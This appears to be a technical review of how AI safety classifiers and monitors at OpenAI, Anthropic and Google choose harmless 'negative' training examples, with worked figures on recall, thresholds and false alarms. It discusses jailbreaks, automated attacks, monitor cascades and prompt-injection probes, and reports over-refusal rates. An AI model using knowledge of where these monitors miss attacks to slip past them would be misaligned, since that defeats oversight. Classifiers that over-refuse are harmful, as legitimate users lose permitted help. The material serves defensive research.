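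The 2022 classifier gave each text eight scores. Five were for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, and three were for severe forms of these, such as hate that threatens or calls for violence. In a sample of user prompts, 0.04% included self-harm and 0.017% included hateful content with threats. At 0.017%, labellers would have to read about 588,000 random prompts to find 100 examples of hateful content with threats.

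The labelling scheme also listed several kinds of harmless text that resemble positives, including sex education, neutral statements about a group, hate speech quoted to comment on it, and neutral depictions of violence.

### Three streams of examples

The team repeated the following procedure as traffic and the classifier changed:

1. Draw a large random pool of production traffic, mask personal information, and score every example with the latest classifier.
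2. Select examples from the pool in three ways in parallel: at random, at random from those that score above a threshold in some category, and by choosing those with scores closest to 0.5.
3. Combine the selections and reweight them by metadata, to make the set more varied.
4. Label the selected examples and add them to the training set.

Step 3 weights each group in proportion to the square root of its number of examples. A group with 10,000 examples would count ten times as much as a group with 100, instead of 100 times as much. The paper does not say which metadata defined the groups.

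An invented example shows what each stream contributes. Suppose the pool has 500,000 exchanges, of which 200 are positives for self-harm. The classifier scores 1,000 exchanges above 0.6, including 120 of the positives, and another 3,000 between 0.4 and 0.6, including 60. The other 20 positives score below 0.4. The developer can label 2,000 exchanges.

| Stream | Exchanges available | Labelled | Share labelled | Expected positives | Expected negatives |
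|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 500,000 | 700 | 0.14% | 0.3 | 699.7 |
| Scores above 0.6 | 1,000 | 700 | 70% | 84 | 616 |
| Scores near 0.5 | 3,000 | 600 | 20% | 12 | 588 |

Most of the positives come from the high-scoring stream. So do the hardest negatives, because the classifier gives a high score to every harmless exchange in that stream. The stream with scores near 0.5 also contains hard negatives, though less extreme ones, and its labels provide correct answers for cases where the classifier is uncertain.

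The random stream contains almost no positives, but it is the only source of ordinary negatives. Without it, the 496,000 low-scoring exchanges would have a keep rate of zero, and training would do little to keep their scores low. It is also the only stream that could include the 20 positives the classifier has missed. A sample of 700 would include one of them only about once in 36 rounds, so a developer needs other ways to find new kinds of harmful text. Markov and colleagues generated synthetic examples and had staff search for failures before each release.

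Selecting training examples by score distorts the next classifier's scores, as hard-negative mining does for object detectors. Markov and colleagues describe no correction for this. A correction would have to account for the metadata weights as well as the three streams.

### The comparison with random sampling

To test this procedure, the team started with 6,000 labelled examples from public data and ran three rounds of selection. In each round, it trained a classifier, scored 500,000 production examples, chose about 2,000 of them, and added these to the training set with labels. It ran the three rounds once with the three streams and once with random sampling alone. The table gives the share of selected examples with each label.

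| Label | Random sampling | Three streams | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10.1 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18.2 |
| Hate with threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 20.7 |
| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17.1 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11.7 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 |
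| None of these | 96.57% | 59.54% | |

The largest ratio, 22.3, is based on very few examples. If the percentages cover all three rounds, random sampling yielded about two threats and the three streams yielded about 40.

The team evaluated each classifier on about 5,500 examples from production traffic. It measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is nearly the same as average precision. The three streams improved AUPRC more than random sampling in every category. The paper's introduction reports a gain of up to tenfold for rare categories but doesn't name the category or give the scores. AUPRC cannot exceed 1, so a tenfold gain requires a starting score of 0.1 or less.

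The paper does not say how the team chose the 5,500 test examples. A random sample would contain only one or two threats, too few for a reliable comparison. If the team added more positives, the base rate and the AUPRC scores were both higher than they would be in live traffic.

The experiment also doesn't show how much the choice of negatives mattered. The three streams supplied about twelve times as many harmful examples as random sampling, and the extra harmful examples could explain the whole gain. Mussmann and colleagues tried to separate the effect of more positives from the effect of better negatives for Quora questions, but Markov and colleagues report no such test.

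Hard negatives also came from texts that were positives for a different score, since each of the eight scores had its own labels. For example, an insult without a threat is a positive for hate and a hard negative for hate with threats. The three streams collected far more of these texts than random sampling did.

### Phrases that occur mostly in positives

Even when a training set has plenty of negatives, too few of them may contain a particular phrase. Markov and colleagues found that their classifier could label the phrase "all immigrants" as hateful on its own. Only four of the 21 training examples that contained the phrase were harmless. The classifier also gave high hate scores to texts with a "#" symbol, probably because many of its hateful examples came from academic collections of short tweets.

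To find such phrases, the team removed pieces of text from training examples for as long as the score stayed at 0.8 or higher. This reduced the average example from 722 characters to 16. The team checked the remaining fragments against other moderation services and keyword lists, and inferred that about 97% were unsafe. Staff labelled the other 3% by hand and added them to the training set, where the harmless ones served as hard negatives.

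The team also wrote matched examples from templates such as "[subject] is selfish". The sentence was a positive example when the subject was a demographic group and a negative example when it was an object such as "black blanket". The classifier therefore could not rely on "black" or "selfish" alone and had to learn the combination.

The next table shows AUPRC on production traffic, averaged over three runs, for three training sets. The first had about 90,000 labelled public examples, the second added 69,000 curated synthetic ones, and the third also added 60,000 labelled production examples.

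| Category | Public | Public and synthetic | Public, synthetic and production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.592 | 0.779 | 0.911 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Hate with threats | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
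| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |

The synthetic examples raised the score for hate from 0.417 to 0.551, and Markov and colleagues attribute the gain to the contrast between matched subjects. They did not test the same number of unmatched examples, so some of the gain may have come from having more data. The score for graphic violence fell.

Production examples then led to a larger gain than the synthetic ones in seven of the eight categories, despite being fewer. Public texts were usually much shorter than real prompts and came from sources such as Wikipedia and Twitter, so neither their positive nor their negative examples closely resembled production traffic.

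Production traffic helped even without labels. In another version of the experiment, the team used 100,000 unlabelled production examples to train the network to represent public and production text in similar ways. With labels only for the public data, this raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281 and the hate score from 0.417 to 0.491. Adding the synthetic examples to this method slightly reduced the hate score, to 0.476, so the benefit of the matched templates depended on how the team trained the rest of the model.

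Adding a large amount of synthetic data made the classifier worse. The team generated twice as many examples as its labelled training set contained and did not check them individually. It labelled an example as harmful if the prompt asked for harmful text or showed only harmful samples, so any text that did not match its prompt got the wrong label. Earlier studies had found such data useful, but most had only a handful of real labels. Markov and colleagues suspect that the errors outweighed the benefit because they already had a large, carefully labelled dataset. Smaller batches of synthetic examples for rare categories, which people inspected and labelled, did improve the classifier.

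### What OpenAI has published since

*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) says that developers of traditional classifiers, such as the classifiers in OpenAI's moderation service, manually curate thousands of safe and unsafe examples. It does not say how they choose the safe examples or what share of them comes from ordinary traffic.

The announcement introduces the gpt-oss-safeguard models. A developer gives the model a written policy along with the text to check, and the model reasons about whether the text breaks the policy. The developer can describe harmless lookalikes in the policy instead of collecting examples of them. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) provides ready-made policies in this form.

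Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform models that read a policy, according to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). The report gives no scores for such classifiers, so the size of their advantage is unclear.

Running a reasoning model on every text would also take too much time and computation. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers with high recall to select relevant content, and an internal reasoning model then reviews it.

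OpenAI's July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent describes a system of this kind for biology. A topical classifier checks whether a text is about biology, and if it is, a reasoning monitor checks whether the text contains dangerous assistance. The two therefore need different negatives. A student's question about cell division is a positive for the topical classifier, whose negatives come from every other subject, but a negative for the reasoning monitor, which has to distinguish dangerous biology from harmless biology.

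| | Topical classifier | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Test examples | Texts representative of production traffic | Attacks that an earlier version missed, and borderline cases |
| Source of labels | Synthetic | Biology experts |
| Recall | 96.0% | 83.8% |
| Precision | 73.7% | 64.7% |

OpenAI set the topical classifier's threshold for a recall of at least 95%. The reasoning monitor's precision could be quite different on live traffic, where positives are probably rarer but most negatives are easier. In its GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI similarly warns that the error rates from one test of the main model do not represent average traffic, because the test consists of deliberately difficult conversations.

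The safeguards section of the ChatGPT agent card describes these tests. OpenAI reused both monitors for GPT-5 in August 2025, and the corresponding section of the GPT-5 card repeats the results. Neither section describes the monitors' training data, including where the negatives came from, their ratio to the positives, and how they were sampled. OpenAI evidently collects attacks that its monitor has missed, since it tests on them, but it does not state in either card whether it also trains on them or on harmless texts that the monitor wrongly flagged.

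### A loose rule before the classifier

Google has published more about the training data for a security system with a similar design. *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (Momeni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes software that searches the company's computer activity logs for attacks. One of its targets is the reverse shell, a command that connects a compromised machine to an attacker and gives the attacker control.

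During setup, a language model writes a rule that searches for suspicious combinations of text, such as a network connection together with the name of a program that runs commands. The rule is deliberately loose so that it misses few attacks, but it also catches many harmless commands, such as one that tests whether a network port is open. A classifier then scores whatever the rule selects. After removing duplicates, the system sends the highest-scoring cases to human analysts.

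| Stage | Average daily output for reverse shells |
|---|---|
| Raw logs | 250 billion events |
| Loose rule | 70,000 |
| Classifier | 5 |
| Tickets for analysts | 0.48 |

The rule passes about one event in 3.6 million to the classifier, so most ordinary commands never reach it. Leaving those commands out of training entirely (a keep rate of zero) does no harm, because the classifier will never have to score them.

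A language model generated the initial training set of 10,000 positives and 10,000 negatives in about 20 minutes, and another model checked each example. Many negatives used the same programs as the attacks but for legitimate purposes, much like OpenAI's matched templates. For example, one harmless command used a networking program to display incoming data, while its malicious counterpart used the same program to hand over control of the machine.

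Momeni and colleagues at Google tested this approach on a year of analysts' tickets, which contained real attacks and hard negatives. The classifier trained on synthetic data reached an F1 of 0.95, compared with 0.88 for one trained on 70 positives and 3,500 negatives that an expert had collected over several days. These scores are compatible with OpenAI's poor results from noisy synthetic data, because the Google team started with few real labels and used a model to filter out faulty examples.

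After deployment, the analysts' decisions become new training labels. Unlike OpenAI in 2022, Google selects only the highest-scoring events for labelling. Momeni and colleagues argue that attacks are so rare that these events will remain informative, and that labelling only these wastes less of the analysts' time. They accept that cases near the classifier's decision boundary are usually important for improving it.

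The team compared a classifier trained once with one retrained every day on the original data and the accumulated labels. The weight of each new label fell to zero over 180 days, and the team also adjusted the weights so that positives and negatives counted equally overall. Both classifiers then screened a year of distinct commands from Google's logs.

| | Trained once | Retrained daily |
|---|---|---|
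| Attacks found | 43 | 53 |
| False alarms | 107 | 30 |
| Precision | 29% | 64% |

The retrained classifier found all 43 attacks that the other classifier found. It avoided 86 of the other classifier's false alarms and raised nine new ones. Much of this improvement probably came from labelled false alarms from real traffic, although the new labels also included attacks.

The comparison does not measure recall, because nobody labelled the events that both classifiers scored as harmless. Attacks that the loose rule discards never reach the classifier or an analyst, so the feedback loop does not detect them either. A random stream like OpenAI's would help little at 250 billion events a day, because even a large sample would almost never contain an attack. Google would have to run simulated attacks to find out what the rule misses.

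## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: synthetic and benign training examples

Anthropic built a training set without live traffic, which OpenAI and Google both used to improve their classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe classifiers that stop a model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A language model generated harmful and harmless examples from written rules, which the team calls a constitution, and outside contractors supplied more harmless ones.

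### Writing rules for the negatives

The paper includes a constitution for chemical weapons. The part on harmful content covers acquiring, producing and deploying the most tightly controlled chemicals. The part on harmless content is much longer and has three groups of topics.

| Group | Examples | Type of negative |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless chemistry | Baking, common medications, school laboratory procedures | Hard, because the subject is the same |
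| Harmful, but not chemistry | Phishing scams, counterfeit money, insider trading | Hard, because the intention is harmful |
| Harmless and not chemistry | Workout plans, film reviews, string theory | Mostly ordinary |

The second group is negative because this classifier looks only for chemical weapons. The third group also contains some lookalikes, such as purifying natural gas and increasing one's concentration at work. These share words with the harmful rules, so they work like OpenAI's matched templates.

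The team built the training set as follows:

1. A model that its developers had trained to be helpful, but not to refuse harmful requests, wrote queries for every category in the constitution.
2. The same model wrote both harmful and harmless answers to each query.
3. Another model removed any refusals that had slipped in.
4. The team varied the examples by translating and paraphrasing them, changing the instructions that precede the conversation, and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards.
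5. It added a pool of harmless examples. Anthropic's announcement of the method (2025) describes these as a fixed set of queries from a contractor.

The variations in step 4 apply to harmless examples as well as harmful ones. If the team had translated only the harmful examples, the classifier could have learned to treat an uncommon language as a sign of danger.

Sharma and colleagues withhold some details for security, and they don't give the training set's overall ratio of harmful to harmless examples. The closest published figure comes from another Anthropic team, which used an early version of the dataset, split evenly between the two, to study classifiers that need less compute.

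### How negatives raised recall

To choose thresholds, Sharma and colleagues limited how often the classifiers could refuse harmless prompts, then maximised recall on a set of jailbreaks. On multi-turn WildChat conversations, for example, the classifiers could add no more than 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate. If better negatives teach the classifier to give harmless chemistry questions lower scores, the developer can lower the threshold and catch more attacks without causing more false alarms.

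Sharma and colleagues tested this by removing all the synthetic negatives that came from the harmless constitution while keeping the contractor pool. They report that including the synthetic negatives improved robustness to jailbreaks by more than 40%. They don't describe replacing the removed examples, so part of the gain may have come from having more training data.

They also removed each of the three groups in turn. Every removal made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier, and no single group mattered most for both classifiers. This is further evidence for mixing hard and ordinary negatives.

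In preliminary experiments, the team looked for harmless topics that a classifier tended to refuse, added those topics to the constitution, and retrained the classifier, which reduced false alarms. This method is a form of hard-negative mining that searches for categories instead of individual examples. One mistake can lead to hundreds of new negatives, but somebody has to recognise what the mistakes have in common.

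More training data substantially increased recall at a fixed false positive rate. More kinds of variation also generally increased recall, in a test that used a quarter of the training data. Neither experiment changed only the negative examples.

How often the classifiers flagged harmless text depended heavily on the kind of text. The next table shows results for the chemical-weapons version. The figures for conversations are increases in refusal rate over the model without classifiers, and the figures for exam questions are false positive rates.

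| Text | Refused or flagged |
|---|---|
| Random conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site | 0.38% |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions | 1.50% |
| Chemistry conversations from WildChat | 3.4% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions | 26.05% |

The classifiers flagged a quarter of the hardest chemistry questions even though their training set included harmless chemistry. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes at the same recall, so Sharma and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to the classifiers' limited understanding of chemistry. The constitution's harmless chemistry topics are also mostly everyday or school-level, so the training set may have contained few negatives as technical as GPQA's questions.

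An earlier prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic because the team had prioritized stopping attacks. The fall to 0.38% cannot be attributed to the harmless constitution alone, because the team also narrowed the subject to chemical weapons, increased the training data, added variations and changed the thresholds. When the team applied its improved methods to the prototype's broader constitution, the classifiers refused about 1.74% of traffic.

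### Negatives too close to the boundary

For the prototype, the team also had a language model invent new attacks and added the successful ones to the training set. The team balanced them with a nearly equal number of harmless questions about dangerous subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. The attacks and questions together made up less than 2% of the training examples.

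At first, many of the attacks used as positive examples drew answers that did not address the original harmful question, and training on them made the classifier refuse too many harmless prompts. The team then kept an attack only if its answer overlapped enough with one from a model without safeguards. False alarms can therefore come from mislabelled positives as well as from poorly chosen negatives.

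In preliminary experiments for the chemical-weapons version, some of the "benign" questions used as negatives also made the training data noisier because they were very close to the harmful categories. The team left out all the data from automated attacks and advises other developers to check that benign queries are not near the boundary.

This advice seems to conflict with the case for hard negatives, probably because the labels were unreliable. A model told to write a harmless question about nerve agents may write one that the constitution forbids, and the question would still be labelled harmless. *RocketQA* had a similar problem with its search results and improved its hard negatives by filtering them with a stronger model. Sharma and colleagues do not report trying this, so their result doesn't show whether accurately labelled questions near the boundary would have helped.

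### Seventy thousand prompts, one epoch

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) studies classifiers that reuse the computations of the model they guard. The researchers trained each classifier on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons and half harmless. Each classifier went through the data once, in about 2,200 batches of 32.

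With a single epoch, the developer has no chance to resample negatives between epochs and only decides which ones to include and how many. Training once on 35,000 different negatives takes as many updates as training ten times on a fixed sample of 3,500, but covers ten times as many examples. The gain in variety may be smaller here, because some of the 35,000 could be variations of the same query.

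Writing negatives from rules also changes which kinds of negatives the classifier trains on. Suppose beekeepers' questions make up 20 in a million harmless exchanges, as in the earlier illustration. A random sample of 35,000 exchanges would have about a 50% chance of containing one. A developer can generate hundreds by adding beekeeping to the constitution, but may generate none if they never think of it. The contractor pool can fill some of these gaps, to the extent that contractors ask the same questions as customers.

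The classifier that did best on the synthetic data was not always the best on new data. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a large model and compared it with smaller models trained in full. On examples like those in the training set, the large model had a much higher loss than smaller models that detected unfamiliar attacks equally well. Loss on held-out synthetic examples might therefore be a poor guide for choosing negatives.

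The test set contained many harmless prompts that look harmful, so the team expected higher false positive rates than on ordinary traffic. It judged the classifiers by recall averaged over false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale. The team did not compare the even split with other ratios.

### Difficult moments in harmless exchanges

The January 2026 system by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues uses a probe that scores an exchange at every token (a word or part of a word) as the model produces it, but the training label covers the whole exchange. A harmful exchange may begin innocently, so training the probe to flag every token would teach it to flag innocent openings.

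The team dealt with this by giving more weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. If zₜ is the probe's log-odds at token t, averaged over the last 16 tokens, the weight of that token is

wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σ exp(zₛ)

where the sum runs over all scored tokens in the exchange. The loss for the exchange is the weighted sum of the losses at each token.

For harmless exchanges, this weighting works much like hard-negative mining. Suppose a harmless exchange has 1,000 tokens, and the averaged log-odds are −6 at 990 of them and 2 at the other ten, perhaps where a student mentions a toxin. With equal weights, the loss is about 0.024. With the team's weights, those ten tokens receive 97% of the weight and the loss is about 2.06, nearly 90 times as large. The larger penalty suits a classifier that can interrupt an answer, because one high score is enough to cause a false alarm.

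When the team held refusals on WildChat at 0.1%, weighting and averaging each reduced the share of attacks that got through, and using both worked best. The weights also change how the probe learns from positives, so the gain does not come only from how it handles negatives.

The probe needed only about 25% of the training data, and adding more did not improve it. Sharma and colleagues had found that fine-tuned language models kept improving with more data. The results may differ because a probe resembles the simple models that soon gain little from additional negatives. The unused examples came from the same synthetic dataset, so this result is only weak evidence about the value of new kinds of negatives.

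### From 0.38% to 0.05%

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared four systems, including their own version of the 2025 design, which has separate classifiers for prompts and outputs. They set thresholds so that the first two systems each refused 0.1% of WildChat. In the third, they set the second stage to flag 0.1% of WildChat when used alone, and the first stage to send it the vast majority of known attacks. The paper doesn't state a WildChat target for the final system.

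| System | Relative computing cost | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The first two systems had the same refusal rate on WildChat, but one refused almost twice as much production traffic as the other. They guarded different models, so the traffic may have differed too. Either way, setting a threshold on a public dataset controls the refusal rate in production only roughly.

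The final system's 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026. The paper compares it with the 0.38% from 2025, but that figure was an increase of 19 refused conversations in a sample of 5,000, which Anthropic's 2025 announcement described as not statistically significant. The 2025 classifiers also covered only chemical weapons, whereas the new ones cover a wider range. The final system refused about a third less often than the team's own version of the older design (0.050% compared with 0.073%), but both intermediate systems refused less often than the final one.

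The fall cannot be attributed to better negatives, because the team changed the architecture, the underlying models and the thresholds. The team also says the exchange classifier required no special training techniques. Both systems in the comparison of separate and combined classifiers used synthetic data from the 2025 method.

A flag rate also differs from a false positive rate because some flags may be correct. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries but defines it as the share of all queries that the system would refuse. The paper does not report how many of the flagged queries were harmless.

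The next table shows what the same flag rate could mean for different numbers of positives. In each case, the system flags 5,000 of 10 million exchanges with 90% recall. The numbers of positives are invented.

| Positives | Correct flags | False flags | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 4,910 | 0.049% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 4,100 | 0.041% | 18% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 500 | 0.005% | 90% |

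When positives are rare, the false positive rate cannot be noticeably higher than the flag rate of 0.05%. To find the actual rate, a developer has to label the flagged exchanges, or a random sample of them. This takes far less work than labelling a sample of all traffic, and the false alarms can then serve as hard negatives.

### What the second stage sees

In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a language-model classifier. This raises the base rate of positives in the second stage but leaves mostly hard negatives there. In the earlier example of 10 million exchanges, the second stage's base rate would be about 1 in 5,500 if the probe forwarded all 100 positives.

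If the whole system has 90% recall and flags 0.05% of all traffic, it wrongly flags 4,910 of the 549,900 harmless exchanges that reach the second stage. That is a false positive rate of 0.9% at that stage, 18 times the whole system's rate. For half the flags to be correct, the second-stage rate would have to fall to about 0.016%.

A random sample of traffic is therefore a poor source of negatives for the second stage, because only about 550 of 10,000 random negatives would reach it. A developer could instead draw all 10,000 from the exchanges that the probe escalates, then label them to remove positives. Leaving out the negatives that the probe doesn't escalate would do little harm, as with Google's loose rule.

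This works only while the probe stays the same. If the developer retrains the probe or lowers its threshold, other kinds of negatives will reach the second stage, some of them missing from its training set. Keeping some ordinary negatives in that set would make such changes safer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues do not say whether they trained the second stage on escalated exchanges. They trained the classifiers in their earlier cascade with their standard method. They set the second stage's threshold on all of WildChat, though a first stage would have removed most of those exchanges.

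The final score for an escalated exchange is a weighted sum of the two classifiers' log-odds, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe's and 0.45 on the second classifier's. If the probe gives a harmless exchange log-odds of 2 (88%) and the second classifier gives it −4 (about 2%), the combined log-odds are −0.7 (33%). The second classifier can therefore offset the probe's high score on a hard negative.

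Combining two classifiers helps most when they make different mistakes. On a collection of attacks, the probe's scores agreed less closely with those of a separate language-model classifier than the scores of two language-model classifiers did with each other, although all of them learned from the same kind of data. There is also some evidence that their false alarms differ. In the 2025 study of classifiers that need less compute, some cascades slightly outperformed their second stage alone. The researchers attribute this to the first stage removing many more would-be false alarms than correct flags.

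The probe flagged more hard negatives (harmless scientific requests) than the language-model classifiers did, even though the team had set the probe and the classifiers to refuse the same share of WildChat. Because the probe also contributes to the final score, some of these mistakes may become refusals.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues suggest that future work could improve classifiers by using training data more representative of production traffic. They also propose generating synthetic examples that teach the intended boundary between harmful and harmless content. Escalated traffic could supply the realistic examples, and both kinds would need careful labelling.

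### Flag rates on later models

Anthropic's more recent models have safeguards for other subjects, including cybersecurity, and some flag far more than 0.05% of traffic. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This is not directly comparable with the 0.05% figure because a session can contain many queries.

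An average also hides large differences between kinds of use. Flagged queries to Fable 5 go to a less capable model. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that this happened in 100% of cases on ProgramBench, one of the tests independent evaluators ran.

These rates can change a lot between releases. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the classifiers for that model would trigger 85% less often, and that the rate on a test called FrontierBench fell from 42% to 5%. The safeguards for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. In the system card, Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because of the model's greater cyber capabilities, while it works on the classifiers' robustness and false positive rate.

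## Google DeepMind's Gemini probes: ordinary, hard and long negatives

Google DeepMind tests its classifiers on several kinds of negative examples and reports a false positive rate for each. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for detecting cyber misuse, such as a request for help breaking into a database. The probes read the activations of the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processes a prompt, and they do not screen its outputs. Google used the findings when it added probes to its public Gemini products.

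Negatives are especially important for this subject because attackers' requests closely resemble common requests from people who defend computer systems. They also somewhat resemble ordinary coding requests, which are even more common.

### Four kinds of negative

The team trained the probes on one set of prompts and tested them on another. It used a third set, the validation set, to choose each probe's threshold and to pick the best of 100 training runs with different random starting values. The validation set lacked three of the four kinds of negative, and the training set also lacked one of those three, long ordinary prompts.

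| Kind of negative | Contents | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary prompts | Mainly chat and coding traffic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short hard negatives | Harmless security questions that experts chose and labelled | Yes | No | Yes |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | Synthetic security conversations that never become malicious | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long ordinary prompts | Coding requests with whole codebases attached | No | No | Yes |

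The short hard negatives include questions about how past attacks worked and requests to check code for weaknesses. The multi-turn ones imitate attacks in which the user's intention becomes clear only after several messages.

Even the ordinary prompts differed between the sets. The training traffic came from one Google product, and the validation and test traffic from another. The validation set had no coding prompts, and the test set had only coding prompts. This tests whether a threshold still works on unfamiliar traffic, but the resulting false positive rate is not an average over everything users ask. It may be higher than that average, because coding prompts resemble cyberattacks more than most chat does.

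The training set was small, with 3,175 prompts. Short ordinary prompts made up 1,206, or 38%. The rest are labelled as short attacks (1,928) and multi-turn attacks (41). There is no separate count for the hard negatives, which may be included in those figures.

### Weighting the errors

Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of the error rates:

weighted error = Σ(wᵢ × errorᵢ) / Σwᵢ

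The error is the false positive rate for a set of negatives, and the share that the probe misses for a set of attacks. The weight is 50 for ordinary negatives, 5 for attacks and 2 for hard negatives. The paper's stated reason is that "true negatives are very rare", where "negatives" is apparently a slip for "positives".

Misuse is rare, so a small change in the false positive rate on ordinary negatives affects many people, which justifies giving those negatives a heavy weight. In the illustration with 10 million exchanges and 100 positives, raising the false positive rate by one percentage point adds about 100,000 false alarms, while raising the share of missed attacks by one point adds a single missed attack. With the weights of 50 and 5, one point on the false positive rate counts as much as ten points on the share of missed attacks. A developer who used them at this base rate would accept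 up to 10,000 extra false alarms to catch one more attack.

The validation set contained no hard negatives, so their weight of 2 had no effect on the threshold. It affected only the overall test scores that the team used to compare classifiers. Those published scores match a weight of 2 for missed attacks, not 5. If the team also used 2 to choose its thresholds, the implied limit would be 4,000 false alarms per attack.

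In an earlier version of the work, missed attacks had a weight of 1. The next table shows the results for the probe the team selected for further experiments.

| Error | Stated weight of 5 for missed attacks | Weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| False positives, short ordinary prompts | 0.7% | 0.21% |
| False positives, short hard negatives | 6.71% | 2.01% |
| False positives, multi-turn hard negatives | 11.48% | 1.64% |
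| False positives, long ordinary prompts | 1.23% | 0.37% |
| Missed short attacks | 8.58% | 16.71% |
| Missed multi-turn attacks | 26.25% | 39.38% |
| Missed long attacks | 3.03% | 9.96% |

The team raised the weight because the probes were missing too many attacks. If all 100 attacks in the illustration were short, the change would raise attacks caught from about 83 to 91 and false alarms from about 21,000 to 70,000, or roughly 6,000 extra false alarms for each additional attack caught.

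Seventy thousand false alarms would be too many if each one blocked a user. The cascade that Cunningham and colleagues tested at Anthropic flagged only 0.05% of production traffic, or 5,000 in 10 million. The Gemini probe's false-alarm rate is more suitable for the first stage of a cascade, where the Google DeepMind team also tested the probe.

### Which negatives cause the false alarms

The selected probe was about ten times as likely to flag a short hard negative as a short ordinary prompt, but ordinary prompts would still cause most of its false alarms. Suppose that short hard negatives make up 1% of harmless traffic and short ordinary prompts make up the rest. The overall false positive rate would then be

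0.99 × 0.7% + 0.01 × 6.71% ≈ 0.76%

About 91% of false alarms would come from ordinary prompts. Halving the false positive rate on ordinary prompts would lower the overall rate to 0.41%, compared with 0.73% for halving it on hard negatives. Hard negatives would cause half of the false alarms if they made up about 9.4% of traffic.

The team also instructed Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify each prompt as an attack or not. It missed the same share of short attacks as the selected probe, 8.58%. It flagged 14.09% of short hard negatives, more than twice the probe's rate, but only 0.25% of short ordinary prompts. With the same mix of traffic, its overall false positive rate would be about 0.39%, roughly half the probe's, so a developer who compared the two only on hard negatives would choose the probe and get more false alarms.

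An overall average can still hide a serious problem for some users. A security company might send mostly hard negatives, and the probe would flag about one in 15 of its short questions. A product that refused every flagged prompt would be of little use to the people who most need help with defence.

The false-alarm rates on hard negatives are also uncertain. The published percentages are consistent with ten false alarms on about 149 short hard negatives and seven on about 61 multi-turn ones. With so few examples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 12% for short hard negatives and from 6% to 22% for multi-turn ones. The estimate for short ordinary prompts is much more precise because the test set has 33,132 of them.

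### What the hard negatives contribute

Kramár and colleagues did not train a probe without hard negatives, so their results do not show how much these examples helped. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, the work on detecting instructions hidden in what an AI agent reads, reports a test of training without hard negatives.

The original training data contained 12,000 to 19,000 negatives for each of six models, all from conversations that included an attack. The researchers added two kinds of matched negative. A clean twin is the same moment in the same task without the attack, and a look-alike is a harmless notice with the attack's formatting. They added only about 450 to 580 look-alikes per model. The table gives the median share of each kind that the probe flagged at a threshold of 0.5, in applications that also appeared in training.

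| Training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57% | 96% |
| With clean twins | 22% | 89% |
| With look-alikes | 37% | 12% |
| With both | 16% | 9% |

Training on clean twins did little to reduce false alarms on look-alikes. Training on look-alikes somewhat reduced false alarms on clean twins, but less than training on clean twins did. A small number of well-chosen negatives can therefore greatly reduce false alarms, but mainly on the kinds of examples they represent.

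The difference was much smaller at a stricter threshold. When the researchers allowed the probe to flag only 1% of the normal material in the training applications, it caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 91% when trained without the extra negatives. Most clean twins score below such a strict threshold, so it hides most of the original probe's fault.

This may also be true of the Gemini probes, because the team chose the probes' thresholds using a heavy penalty for false alarms on ordinary traffic. Hard negatives might then help users who ask security questions more than they reduce the overall number of false alarms.

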